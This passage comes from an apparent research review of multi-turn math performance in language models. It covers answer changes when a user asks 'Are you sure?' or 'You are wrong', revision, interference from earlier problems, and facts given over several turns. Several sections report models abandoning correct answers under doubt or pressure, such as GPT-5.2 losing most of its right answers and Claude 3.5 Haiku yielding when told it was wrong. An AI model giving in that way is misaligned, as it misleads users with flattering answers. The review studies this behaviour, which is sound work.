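|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
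| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 | 19 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 67 | 0.17 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started only two correct answers apart, but when asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its correct answers. Solving the problems again would have produced about as many corrections as losses, so random variation can't explain 72 losses against 6 corrections. The small gains for the other two models could easily be chance. A strong first score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to doubt. Because "Are you sure?" was the only prompt in this comparison, the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 gave in to the doubt or found errors that weren't there.

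### Asking again and again

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, Jiahang He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested the Markov model on multiple-choice math word problems from the MathQA collection. After the first answer, they sent the same follow-up nine times. They estimated *c* and *r* from the observed transitions and calculated the accuracy the language model would eventually reach.

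| Model | Follow-up | First turn (%) | Lowest in ten turns (%) | Projected long-run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Think again" | 40.7 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Are you sure?" | 41.4 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "You are wrong" | 41.0 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Think again" | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Are you sure?" | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
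| GPT-4.1-nano | "You are wrong" | 31.5 | 19.1 | 21.8 |

The last two columns don't show second-turn scores. The second-turn score can't be lower than the lowest of the ten turns, so one "Are you sure?" lowered Gemini's score by at most 5 points, although its projected long-run loss is 15.6 points. The second-turn loss was probably much smaller. If Gemini reached 36.4% only at the tenth turn, and it changed answers at constant rates, each request closed about 4% of the remaining gap to the projected long-run score, which would make the second-turn loss about 0.7 points.

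The long-run figures also depend on the rates staying constant. Because problems differ, an answer that the language model keeps through several challenges is probably one it gives reliably. The loss rate should therefore fall over time, and the projected accuracy may be too low. The constant-rate model fit the results unevenly. With "Think again", its predictions for the tenth turn were off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. With "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano fell below its projected long-run accuracy within ten turns.

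The low first scores partly reflect the answer format. The models had to reply with a single letter and no working, so they could not write out a calculation to check it when asked to reconsider. Some of the decline may be a drift towards guessing, since a model choosing at random among five options would average 20% accuracy whatever its first score. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on a much harder set of questions started at about 10% and rose by about 2 points over the ten turns.

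As a control, Jiahang He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without any challenge. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and they concluded that pressure from the prompts caused most of the losses. Their conclusion is convincing for "Think again" and "You are wrong", where accuracy fell by more than 10 points, but less so for "Are you sure?", where it fell by at most 5.

In another version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason step by step, and each follow-up came with a reworded copy of the problem. Its accuracy started at about 81%. Over six turns, it fell as low as 71.5% when the follow-ups began with "Are you sure?" and 50.0% when they began with "You are wrong". The follow-ups otherwise had the same form, so the extra fall of about 20 points is evidence that the model gives in on math problems when told it is wrong.

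### When revision helps

Revision can raise accuracy considerably, especially when the first score is low. Tianzhu Zhang tested 28 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on GSM8K in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). A second pass raised the score of 16 models, lowered it for 10 and left 2 unchanged. The counts for three of these models show how much the effect of revision depends on starting accuracy.

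| Model | First accuracy (%) | *c* (%) | *r* (%) | *r*/*c* | *r*/*c* needed to break even | Second accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4 | 19.1 | 35.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5 | 4.2 | 48.1 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 86.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5 | 2.5 | 27.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed almost a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its score rose by over 25 points because so few of its answers had been correct at first. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost only 2.5% of its correct answers and corrected more than a quarter of its wrong ones, but its score fell slightly because most of its answers had already been correct.

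Many of the first scores are too low to measure the models' ability at grade-school math fairly. Tianzhu Zhang reports first scores of 71.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 40.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.4% and 95.1% for the same two models on GSM8K.

The answer format is the most likely reason for the low scores. Several of the prompts asked directly for a final answer, and most models given such prompts scored below 50%. Reasoning models that wrote out their working before answering scored between 55% and 95%. Unreadable answers explain little of the shortfall in the one low-scoring run with a full count of them. In that run, OLMo-3-7B scored 40.4%, and the parser failed on only 18 of its 1,319 first answers. The run also limited replies to 256 tokens, which left little room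 for working.

Llama-3.1-8B's large gain may therefore come mostly from a second chance after a poor first prompt. Jie Huang and colleagues had earlier found the same problem on a writing task. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but a better first prompt scored 81.8% on its own, and adding self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Token limits can have a similar effect. About half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning finished, so a second pass also gave it more tokens to reason with.

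The rule for accepting a revision also affected the scores. In some runs, the model had to write KEEP or CHANGE, and the program kept the old answer if the model's choice was unclear. An unchanged score in these runs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose to keep its answers. OLMo-3-7B scored the same before and after because the program kept every readable first answer, 432 of them by default. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% on the second pass under this rule, but 0% when the new answers it wrote were graded without the rule.

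Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) report in *Another Turn, Better Output?* that Llama-3.1-8B's score on 50 very hard competition problems rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, averaged over several prompts, during twelve turns of requests to improve or extend a solution. Asking for more detail on each step raised the score to about 82%, while "improve it" raised it to about 34%. The model started with very few correct answers, so it had very few to lose. The result needs confirmation, because 82% is surprisingly high for a model of this size on such problems and another language model did the grading.

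Models can also notice real mistakes without being asked. Silver and colleagues planted an error in the opening of a model's solution, such as a changed operator or a shifted decimal point, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right answer 89.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% without a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B did so 43.1% of the time, and the three smallest models between 9% and 12%. Every altered solution contained an error, so this test measures something close to the repair rate and doesn't measure how often a model would find fault with correct work.

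A system can reduce losses by choosing which answers to revise. Tianzhu Zhang trained small classifiers to make that choice using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this selective policy scored 43.6%, barely more than the 43.0% from revising every answer. He also decided in advance whether each model would keep every first answer, revise every answer or revise selectively. On GSM8K, the chosen policy still scored lower than the first answers for three models. These comparisons are exploratory, because it isn't clear from the records that every run kept the classifier's training data separate from the test data. Developers can also train the model itself to revise more carefully, which changes *c* and *r* directly.

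## A new, unrelated problem in the same conversation

Suppose the user accepts the answer of 26 rolls and moves on to the problem about the train's average speed. A wrong count of the rolls can't affect the new problem, and the user hasn't questioned the model's answer, which might have led the model to abandon it. If the model still does reliably worse than when it is given the train problem alone, the cause is context interference.

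### The same problems at four positions

The most detailed measurements come from Jipei He and colleagues, who turned a benchmark of *N* problems into *N* four-turn conversations, with every problem appearing once at each position. They ran each conversation four times, and in each run the model continued from its own earlier replies. Each problem kept the same four random seeds at every position. The first-turn scores are the no-history baseline.

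| Model | Benchmark | Alone (%) | Turn 2 (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | AIME 2025 | 60.83 | 30.00 | 44.17 | 47.50 |
| | AMC23 | 76.47 | 52.21 | 73.53 | 78.68 |
| | MATH-500 | 96.00 | 90.50 | 96.55 | 97.30 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 63.64 | 75.25 | 75.25 | 75.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME 2025 | 61.67 | 47.50 | 39.17 | 43.33 |
| | AMC23 | 77.94 | 66.91 | 72.79 | 77.94 |
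| | MATH-500 | 96.65 | 94.30 | 97.30 | 97.55 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 68.81 | 79.80 | 79.92 | 79.92 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | AIME 2025 | 47.50 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 34.17 |
| | AMC23 | 92.65 | 94.12 | 93.38 | 92.65 |
| | MATH-500 | 95.00 | 94.50 | 94.05 | 93.75 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 58.59 | 60.86 | 56.19 | 56.94 |

AMC23 here means 34 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME. GPQA-Diamond is the set of science questions.

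Qwen3.5-4B lost 31 points on AIME in the second turn, 24 on AMC23 and 5.5 on MATH-500. By the fourth turn it had fully recovered on AMC23 and MATH-500 and regained more than half of the AIME loss, so more history does not always do more harm, at least for this model. The other two models never recovered on AIME. Qwen3-4B Instruct had a net loss of only half a point on MATH-500 in the second turn. Of its 2,000 paired answers, 47 went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right.

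In many cases the models could still solve the problems but did so less reliably. Qwen3.5-4B got at least one of its four answers right on 98.6% of MATH-500 problems when they were asked alone and on 98.2% in the second turn, although its average accuracy fell by 5.5 points. For Qwen3.5-9B on AMC23, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 85% to 91% while average accuracy fell by 11 points. Each of the four runs had its own first reply, so some conversation histories may lower accuracy much more than others. In other cases the share of problems solved at least once also fell. For Qwen3.5-4B it went from 80% to 53% on AIME and from 85% to 74% on AMC23, and for Qwen3-4B Instruct it went from 67% to 50% on AIME.

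The 31-point loss amounts to 37 answers out of 120, but AIME has only 30 problems, so a few awkward ones could account for a good part of it. The drop reappeared when the researchers generated a new set of first replies, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 21.67% in the second turn. It also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which scored 34% when the problems were asked alone and averaged 24% over turns two to four, across three sets of random seeds. All of these models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the losses may not carry over to leading models.

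A still smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was tested at two stages of training. The earlier version had learned by imitating worked solutions. The later one, DeepScaleR, had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Both answered AIME problems alone and after the same first exchanges, which the earlier version had written. The earlier version's score fell from 25.6% to 14.7%, and DeepScaleR's fell from 28.9% to 20.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't create the drop in this case and doesn't seem to have made it worse. The losses of 10.8 and 8.1 points are too close to rank, because the standard deviation of scores between sets of seeds was as high as 2.7 points.

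### Losses after right and wrong first answers

Across the three Qwen models combined, math scores fell by 0.53 points when the first answer was right and by 19.72 points when it was wrong. The 95% interval for the change after a right answer runs from a loss of 1.48 points to a gain of 0.51, so the change could be zero. After a wrong answer, the interval runs from a loss of 14.38 points to a loss of 25.08.

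These figures pool turns two to four, which hides a loss in the second turn after a right first answer. For the second turn alone, the published counts add up to a loss of 2.5 points after a right first answer and 26.3 points after a wrong one. In turns three and four, the models did slightly better after a right first answer than they did without the earlier turns. Right first answers are also far more common than wrong ones, so the smaller loss still affects many answers. The models lost a net 280 correct answers in the second turn, of which 155 followed a right first answer, and Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 112 of those 155.

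A wrong first answer affects some models much more than others. In the table, "alone" means accuracy on the same second-turn problems with no conversation history.

| Model and benchmark | First answer right: alone (%) | With history (%) | First answer wrong: alone (%) | With history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, AIME 2025 | 64.4 | 39.7 | 55.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AMC23 | 73.1 | 59.6 | 87.5 | 28.1 |
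| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH-500 | 96.3 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH-500 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 88.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct, MATH-500 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On MATH-500, a wrong first answer lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen3.5 models by more than 34 points but did not lower Qwen3-4B Instruct's. Over all three later turns, Instruct got 283 of 300 problems right after a wrong first answer, the same number as when it was given the problems alone.

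This fits poorly with the idea that wrong reasoning in the history spreads to the next problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context make later reasoning more likely to contain errors with a similar structure, even when the model can identify the solutions as wrong. Instruct should be the most exposed to this effect, because its full working stays in the history, whereas the Qwen3.5 models' history keeps only the final part of each earlier reply. The effect may be weak when the next problem is different, in which case something else must explain the large losses in the Qwen3.5 models.

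### Unfinished first replies

One possible cause is an empty reply in the conversation history, which occurs when a Qwen3.5 model reaches the token limit while still reasoning. In the next turn, the model's input contains the first problem, the empty reply and the second problem. The model may treat both problems as unsolved, spend much of its reasoning on the first, or put the first problem's answer last. The scorer takes the last boxed answer, so a reply that solved both problems but ended with the answer to the first would be marked wrong.

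This explanation is an inference that Jipei He and colleagues did not test, but several of their results fit it. Unfinished replies were probably common on AIME. In one set of first replies by Qwen3.5-4B, the median reasoning was about 63,400 tokens long, and the limit was 81,920. On AMC23, where the limit was only 32,768, Qwen3.5-4B scored 16 points below Instruct when problems were asked alone, although it beat Instruct by 13 points on the harder AIME. Running out of tokens would explain that reversal. When Instruct runs out, its partial working stays in the history because it has no separate reasoning to strip out, so its history shouldn't contain an empty reply of this kind.

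After a wrong first answer on MATH-500, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.5% in the second turn, 83.8% in the third and 91.3% in the fourth. This recovery also fits this explanation, because by the third turn the faulty exchange no longer comes directly before the new problem.

Giving a model two problems to solve at once does lower its accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put two independent olympiad problems in one message and asked for both answers. Five larger models scored 10 to 20 points lower than with one problem per message. Arushi Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) found a similar contrast with short word problems in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Models stayed fairly accurate when given a moderate number of extra problems that they could ignore. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2% when they also had to do some counting, and to 85.1% when they had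 to do extra arithmetic.

Empty replies can't explain all of the lost answers. Of the 37 AIME answers that Qwen3.5-4B lost in the second turn, 18 followed a right first answer, which normally means that the model finished its first reply. A direct test would be to count the empty messages and score those conversations separately.

### Shorter reasoning

Conversation history can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. Rodionov and colleagues measured this in the second turn of conversations that began with an unrelated problem. They used the 400 math problems in IMOAnswerBench, which are olympiad-level and have short answers.

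| Model | Alone (%) | Second turn (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.0 | 28,771 | 17,404 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 69.3 | 24,180 | 19,831 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 72.8 | 29,615 | 30,421 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 71.0 | 9,240 | 7,530 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 82.5 | 23,090 | 21,693 |

These losses are much smaller than those of the small Qwen models on AIME. With 400 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the three smallest losses could be chance. The two models that lost the most accuracy, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, also cut the most tokens from their reasoning. Nearly every reply finished within the 80,000-token limit, so unfinished replies can't explain these losses.

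In the second turn, the model mostly cuts reasoning that comes after it reaches an answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after 753 tokens in the second turn, compared with 797 when given the problem alone. The checking that followed shrank by about 21%. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) also reports considerably shorter replies in dialogues, including those with no instruction to be brief.

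Models might check their work less after earlier exchanges because they wrote a different solution, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed. They took nearly finished reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B had written with no history, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 12% of the time with no history, 19% with one unrelated exchange before the problem, and 29% with four. For Gemma 4 31B the figures were 35%, 57% and 61%. The earlier exchanges therefore made the models stop checking sooner, even when the work so far was identical. In a related test, Qwen3-32B gave its own partial solutions the highest confidence rating 62% of the time without history and 78% with it.

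Less checking probably lowers accuracy somewhat on hard problems, but accuracy can still fall when the reasoning stays nearly as long. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on examples preceded by irrelevant text or conversation. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation cut its reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,611 and its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. After the training, its reasoning shortened only slightly, from 2,869 tokens to 2,606, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. The extra checking seems to have been less effective than checking done without the unrelated conversation.

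Shorter reasoning can help under a tight token limit, which may be why the Qwen3.5 models improved on GPQA-Diamond. Jipei He and colleagues capped replies to those questions at 32,768 tokens. If history made the replies shorter, more would have finished, and the scores could rise without any improvement in reasoning. The researchers did not test this explanation either, but it fits the results in *Reasoning Shift*, which used a higher limit. There, history shortened reasoning on the same questions by 58% to 74%, and all five models lost between 1 and 8 points of accuracy.

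Shorter reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the AIME losses. In four timed AIME conversations, Qwen3.5-4B wrote 9% fewer tokens with history than without it. That reduction seems too small to halve the score, but four conversations are too few to be sure.

### Attention to the history and attempts to repair the loss

Jipei He and colleagues also looked for the interference inside the models. Attention alone doesn't explain it. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B Instruct lost far less accuracy than Qwen3.5-4B, even though it gave its earlier replies a larger share of attention in both an early layer (39% against about 15%) and a middle one (13% against about 10%).

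They then measured how far the history moved a model's internal representation of a problem. For problem *x* and history *H*, the shift is *h*(*x* | *H*) − *h*(*x* | ∅), where *h* is a layer's output averaged over the problem's tokens and ∅ means no history. They compared 8,192 combinations of problem and history for each model. Nearly all of the shift came from an overall average and separate effects of the problem and the history. The part specific to a particular pairing made up less than 2% of the shift's squared length in a middle layer. That part had a consistent pattern, in which problems that responded alike to one history tended to respond alike to another. The analysis shows that unrelated text changes the representation of the new problem, but it doesn't connect the shift to wrong answers.

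The next experiment gives more direct evidence by varying only how the model processes the earlier conversation. Qwen3.5-4B answered AIME problems in the fourth turn, always after the same three exchanges. The accuracy figures are averages over three sets of seeds, and the reply lengths come from one of those sets.

| Treatment of the history | Accuracy (%) | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
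| Unchanged | 46.1 | 53,498 |
| Short summary in place of the three exchanges | 67.5 | 47,474 |
| At most one earlier exchange kept | 36.4 | 65,853 |
| Attention limited to the top 25% of the history | 49.7 | 53,066 |
| Attention limited to the top 50% of the history | 51.1 | 52,353 |
| STAIR | 68.3 | 53,402 |

The summary, which the same model wrote without seeing the new problem, raised accuracy by 21 points. This score is higher than the 60.83% the model reached when given the new problem alone, but that baseline comes from a single set of 120 answers, so the difference could be chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that removing earlier replies also recovers part of the lost accuracy when a problem's facts arrive over several turns.

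A shorter history didn't help by itself. Keeping at most one earlier exchange cut the average prompt length by more than half but lowered accuracy by 10 points. With so little history, the fourth turn often resembles a second turn, where this model does worst. If the exchange it keeps has an empty reply, the model again faces two unanswered problems, whereas a summary contains no empty reply. Keeping one exchange also produced the longest replies of any treatment, which is consistent with extra work on an old problem but not with a loss of checking. This explanation is again an inference.

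Limiting attention to the highest-ranked parts of the history raised scores by only 4 to 5 points, about as much as they varied between sets of seeds. The limit applied only to the eight layers with full attention, so the other 24 could still pass along information from the rest of the history.

STAIR, the researchers' own method, adds information from the earlier problems. It saves the keys and values that the model computed while writing its earlier replies, including the reasoning that the visible history leaves out. When the model processes a new problem, three of its layers read this store twice, once with the ordinary query *q* and once with a reflected query

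*q*′ = *q* − 2(*u*·*q*)*u*,

where *u* is a learned direction of length 1. The two queries give saved token *j* the weights *πⱼ* and *πⱼ*′. STAIR adds the difference between the two readings, Σ(*πⱼ*′ − *πⱼ*)*vⱼ*, to the layer's output, where *vⱼ* is the token's saved value. Training adjusts only the directions, which contain 12,288 numbers in total, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

Over turns two to four of the original conversations, STAIR raised Qwen3.5-4B's average on AIME from 40.6% to 52.2%, still below its score when the problems were asked alone. Across the three Qwen models and three math benchmarks, the pooled gain was 8.2 points after a wrong first answer and 0.8 after a right one. On GPQA-Diamond, however, STAIR lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average by 4 points.

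Jipei He and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that work on earlier problems can help with later ones. Their control experiments only partly support this. With the fresh set of first replies, STAIR raised second-turn accuracy from 21.7% to 48.3%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones gave 37.2%, and rescaling the ordinary attention output without reading the store gave 36.7%. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning where to look in the earlier work. Some of the gain may come from disrupting whatever the unmodified model does wrong with the conversation history.

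### Switching from a different kind of task

Research on this effect began with conversations that switch from one task to another. In *LLM Task Interference*, Akash Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models up to six turns of one task, such as summarizing news articles, and then a question from a different task. They used reference answers as the earlier replies, so mistakes in the history couldn't cause a drop in performance.

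One of the final tasks was multiple-choice abstract algebra. GPT-4 got 58.6% of these questions right with no earlier turns. After six turns of summarizing, classifying film reviews or answering questions about tweets, its score fell by 8% to 9% of its original value, or 4 to 5 points. After six turns of other algebra questions, it barely changed. The other three models scored between 21% and 31% with no earlier turns, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their results are weak evidence about mathematics. Mistral-7B's score fell by 23% after summarizing and rose by 12% after film reviews, but each change is about five questions or fewer out of 99. Some models also failed more often to answer in the required format after a switch, which would lower their scores even if the mathematics was right.

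The researchers found that the length of the replies in the earlier task didn't predict how much it hurt performance on the final task, and the similarity between the two tasks predicted this only weakly. Part of the effect seems to depend on the particular model.

In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) instead compared scores after a history from another task with scores after an equally long history from the same task. GPT-4.1-mini's score on multiple-choice math questions was 15.7% lower after three film-review classifications than after three math questions. It was only 4.8% lower after three questions about images, so a bigger change of subject doesn't always lower the score more. These figures may overstate the interference, because solved math questions can serve as examples and raise the baseline score.

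Models may make more mistakes on a new problem when it resembles the old one. When Arushi Gupta and colleagues added extra word problems to the same message, those that shared the target problem's topic but needed a different operation lowered accuracy more than dissimilar ones did. A second baker problem could therefore lead to more errors than the train problem, although nobody has shown this across separate turns.

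### A possible mechanism from a toy model

Models learn from examples in their input as well as from training, and this ability may explain why an earlier task lingers. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied the effect in small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that they trained from scratch on pairs of numbers. Each input *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂) came with an output *y* from one of two families of functions:

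- linear: *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂
- quadratic: *y* = (*w*₁*x*₁² + *w*₂*x*₂²)/√3

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ were random and hidden, so the network had to infer the function from the examples. In the test, it read up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and predicted the quadratic function's output for a new input.

More linear examples generally made the prediction worse, and more quadratic examples improved it, though each one helped less than the one before. Recovery took longer after a long run of linear examples. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first. The one exception was that a few linear examples could reduce the error when the network had seen very few quadratic ones.

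The order of training affected how well the network recovered. A network trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones adapted fastest to a switch to quadratic examples, but it had partly forgotten how to handle linear functions. A network trained on both families in random order throughout recovered least. None of the networks had been trained on sequences that contained a switch.

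Rød and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large language models. The analogy is also imperfect because their network can identify the new function only from examples, whereas the train problem states everything the model needs. The model is more likely to carry over a habit from an earlier exchange, such as how long to reason or when to stop checking, than a wrong belief about the train.

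## Problems whose facts arrive after the first answer

A model can solve the train problem without referring to the baker problem, but to understand a late fact it needs the earlier message that the fact completes. For example, in the version of the baker problem that leaves out the tray size, the model assumes that each tray holds 10 rolls, for a total of 120. It subtracts the 70 sold and answers 50. The user then adds that each tray holds 8.

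The model now has everything it needs to reach 26, but the conversation also contains a finished calculation with the wrong tray size. The model could start again from 12 × 8. It could also adjust the old answer, which works if it subtracts 2 rolls for each of the 12 trays (50 − 24 = 26) but fails if it subtracts only 2 rolls in total and answers 48. Or it could keep the 120, subtract the 8 as one more quantity, and answer 42. Both wrong answers keep part of the first calculation, so both are cases of early commitment. Unlike in error carry-over, the model would do best to discard the first result.

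### Splitting a problem into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in more than 200,000 simulated conversations across six tasks, including grade-school math from GSM8K.

In one of the GSM8K problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The sharded version has five pieces:

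1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say 3 hours. That is reasonable given what it has read so far, but the next message changes the correct answer to 5 hours.

The researchers made such versions by having GPT-4o cut each problem into segments that each carried one piece of information. They dropped any problem with fewer than three segments. GPT-4o then reworded the segments as chat messages, with the question first and the rest written so that they could follow in any order. As a check, a model answered each problem ten times in its original form, ten times with the pieces joined in one message, and ten times with the joined pieces shuffled. A problem passed only if both joined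 versions scored at least 80% as well as the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every problem by hand. The preprint *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a final set of 103 math problems.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, with access to all the pieces of the problem. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it lightly. If the tested model asked how many rolls a tray holds, the simulated user could reply with that fact. GPT-4o-mini also sorted each reply from the tested model into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a discussion or an attempt at an answer. When a reply contained an attempt, GPT-4o-mini extracted the number and a program compared it with the reference answer. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The tested model's instructions did not mention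 that facts would arrive over several turns.

The researchers also checked a sample of the simulated conversations by hand. The paper gives the sample size as both 100 and 200 conversations, spread over four tasks. In the math conversations, the simulated user revealed exactly one whole piece in 93.4% of its turns, the sorting was correct 95.6% of the time, and the extraction was correct 98.4% of the time. The researchers judged 96% of the math conversations valid overall. That could be as few as 24 out of 25 conversations, so the true error rate may be several times higher than 4%.

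### The math scores

Fifteen models answered every problem ten times in each of three conditions: the original problem in one message, its pieces joined in one message, and its pieces sent one per turn. The table shows the math results for eight of the models and the average for all fifteen.

| Model | All at once (%) | Pieces joined (%) | One piece per turn (%) | Loss from all at once (points) |
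|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 37.4 | 26.5 |
| Phi-4 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 52.5 | 36.7 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 67.3 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 25.9 |
| Average of 15 models | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |

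Every model lost at least 15 points. The new wording explains very little of this loss, because joining the reworded pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 1 point on average. Simulation errors could explain a few more points but are unlikely to explain 27.

The paper's best-known figure is an average fall of 39% across all six tasks, measured as a share of each model's own single-turn score. The same calculation for math alone gives 31%. The overall average is higher because scores fell more on some other tasks, especially database queries, where the mean score fell from about 88% to 36%.

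The scoring favours the multi-turn condition. A model gets credit if any answer in the conversation is right, and the conversation stops there, so a model with five turns has up to five attempts and can't later replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it guesses 8 rolls to a tray before the user gives that number, it still gets credit. Grading only the last answer would lower the multi-turn scores or leave them unchanged. A smaller effect may work against the multi-turn condition, because a model that asks another question after the user has given the last piece of the problem gets no reply and no credit.

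A seventh task suggests that spreading work over several turns isn't harmful in itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten German sentences into English, given either all at once or two per turn, and the translations were no worse when the sentences were spread out. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the math problem.

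### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score of 60% could mean that a model always solves the same 60% of the problems or that it solves nearly all of them some of the time. To distinguish these cases, Laban and colleagues computed two more numbers from each problem's ten runs. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the model's best performance on that problem. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They averaged each number over all the problems.

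Suppose there are ten problems, and a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0. Given everything at once, the model solves nine problems in all ten runs and never solves the tenth. Its average score is 90, its aptitude is 90, and its unreliability is 0. With one piece per turn, its average falls to 60, which could happen in either of these ways:

- The model always solves six problems and never solves the other four. Aptitude falls to 60 and unreliability stays at 0.
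- The model solves three problems in six of the ten runs, another six problems in seven of the ten, and the last problem never. Each of the first nine problems has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0. Aptitude stays at 90, but unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

The results were closer to the second pattern. Across the six tasks, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same problem. The models could usually still solve the problem in some conversations, much as Qwen3.5-4B could still solve nearly all of the MATH-500 problems at least once after an unrelated exchange.

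These measures are coarse for math, where each answer is either right or wrong. A problem that the model solves in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one it solves in seven. A moderate drop in the chance of success on every problem would therefore look like a large rise in unreliability with almost no loss of aptitude.

### Two turns, low temperature and longer reasoning

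Most of these conversations had more than two turns, so their scores don't directly measure a second-turn loss, but a smaller experiment does. The researchers took 31 problems from several tasks, including math, each split into eight pieces. They then merged pieces to make versions that gave the same content in one to eight messages.

GPT-4o had an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 19 when it received the whole problem in one message. Splitting the problem into two messages lowered its aptitude to 87 and raised its unreliability to 49. GPT-4o-mini's aptitude fell from 90 to 68, and its unreliability rose from 32 to 45. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. That describes aptitude fairly well, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces. They also point out that problems with eight pieces are more complex than the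 usual problems with three to five, so models may lose less performance in the second turn of a simple word problem.

Less random sampling did not eliminate the unreliability. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero the model should never do so. When GPT-4o received the whole problem at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When it received one piece per turn, unreliability was still 29.7 with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at zero. Commercial services aren't perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

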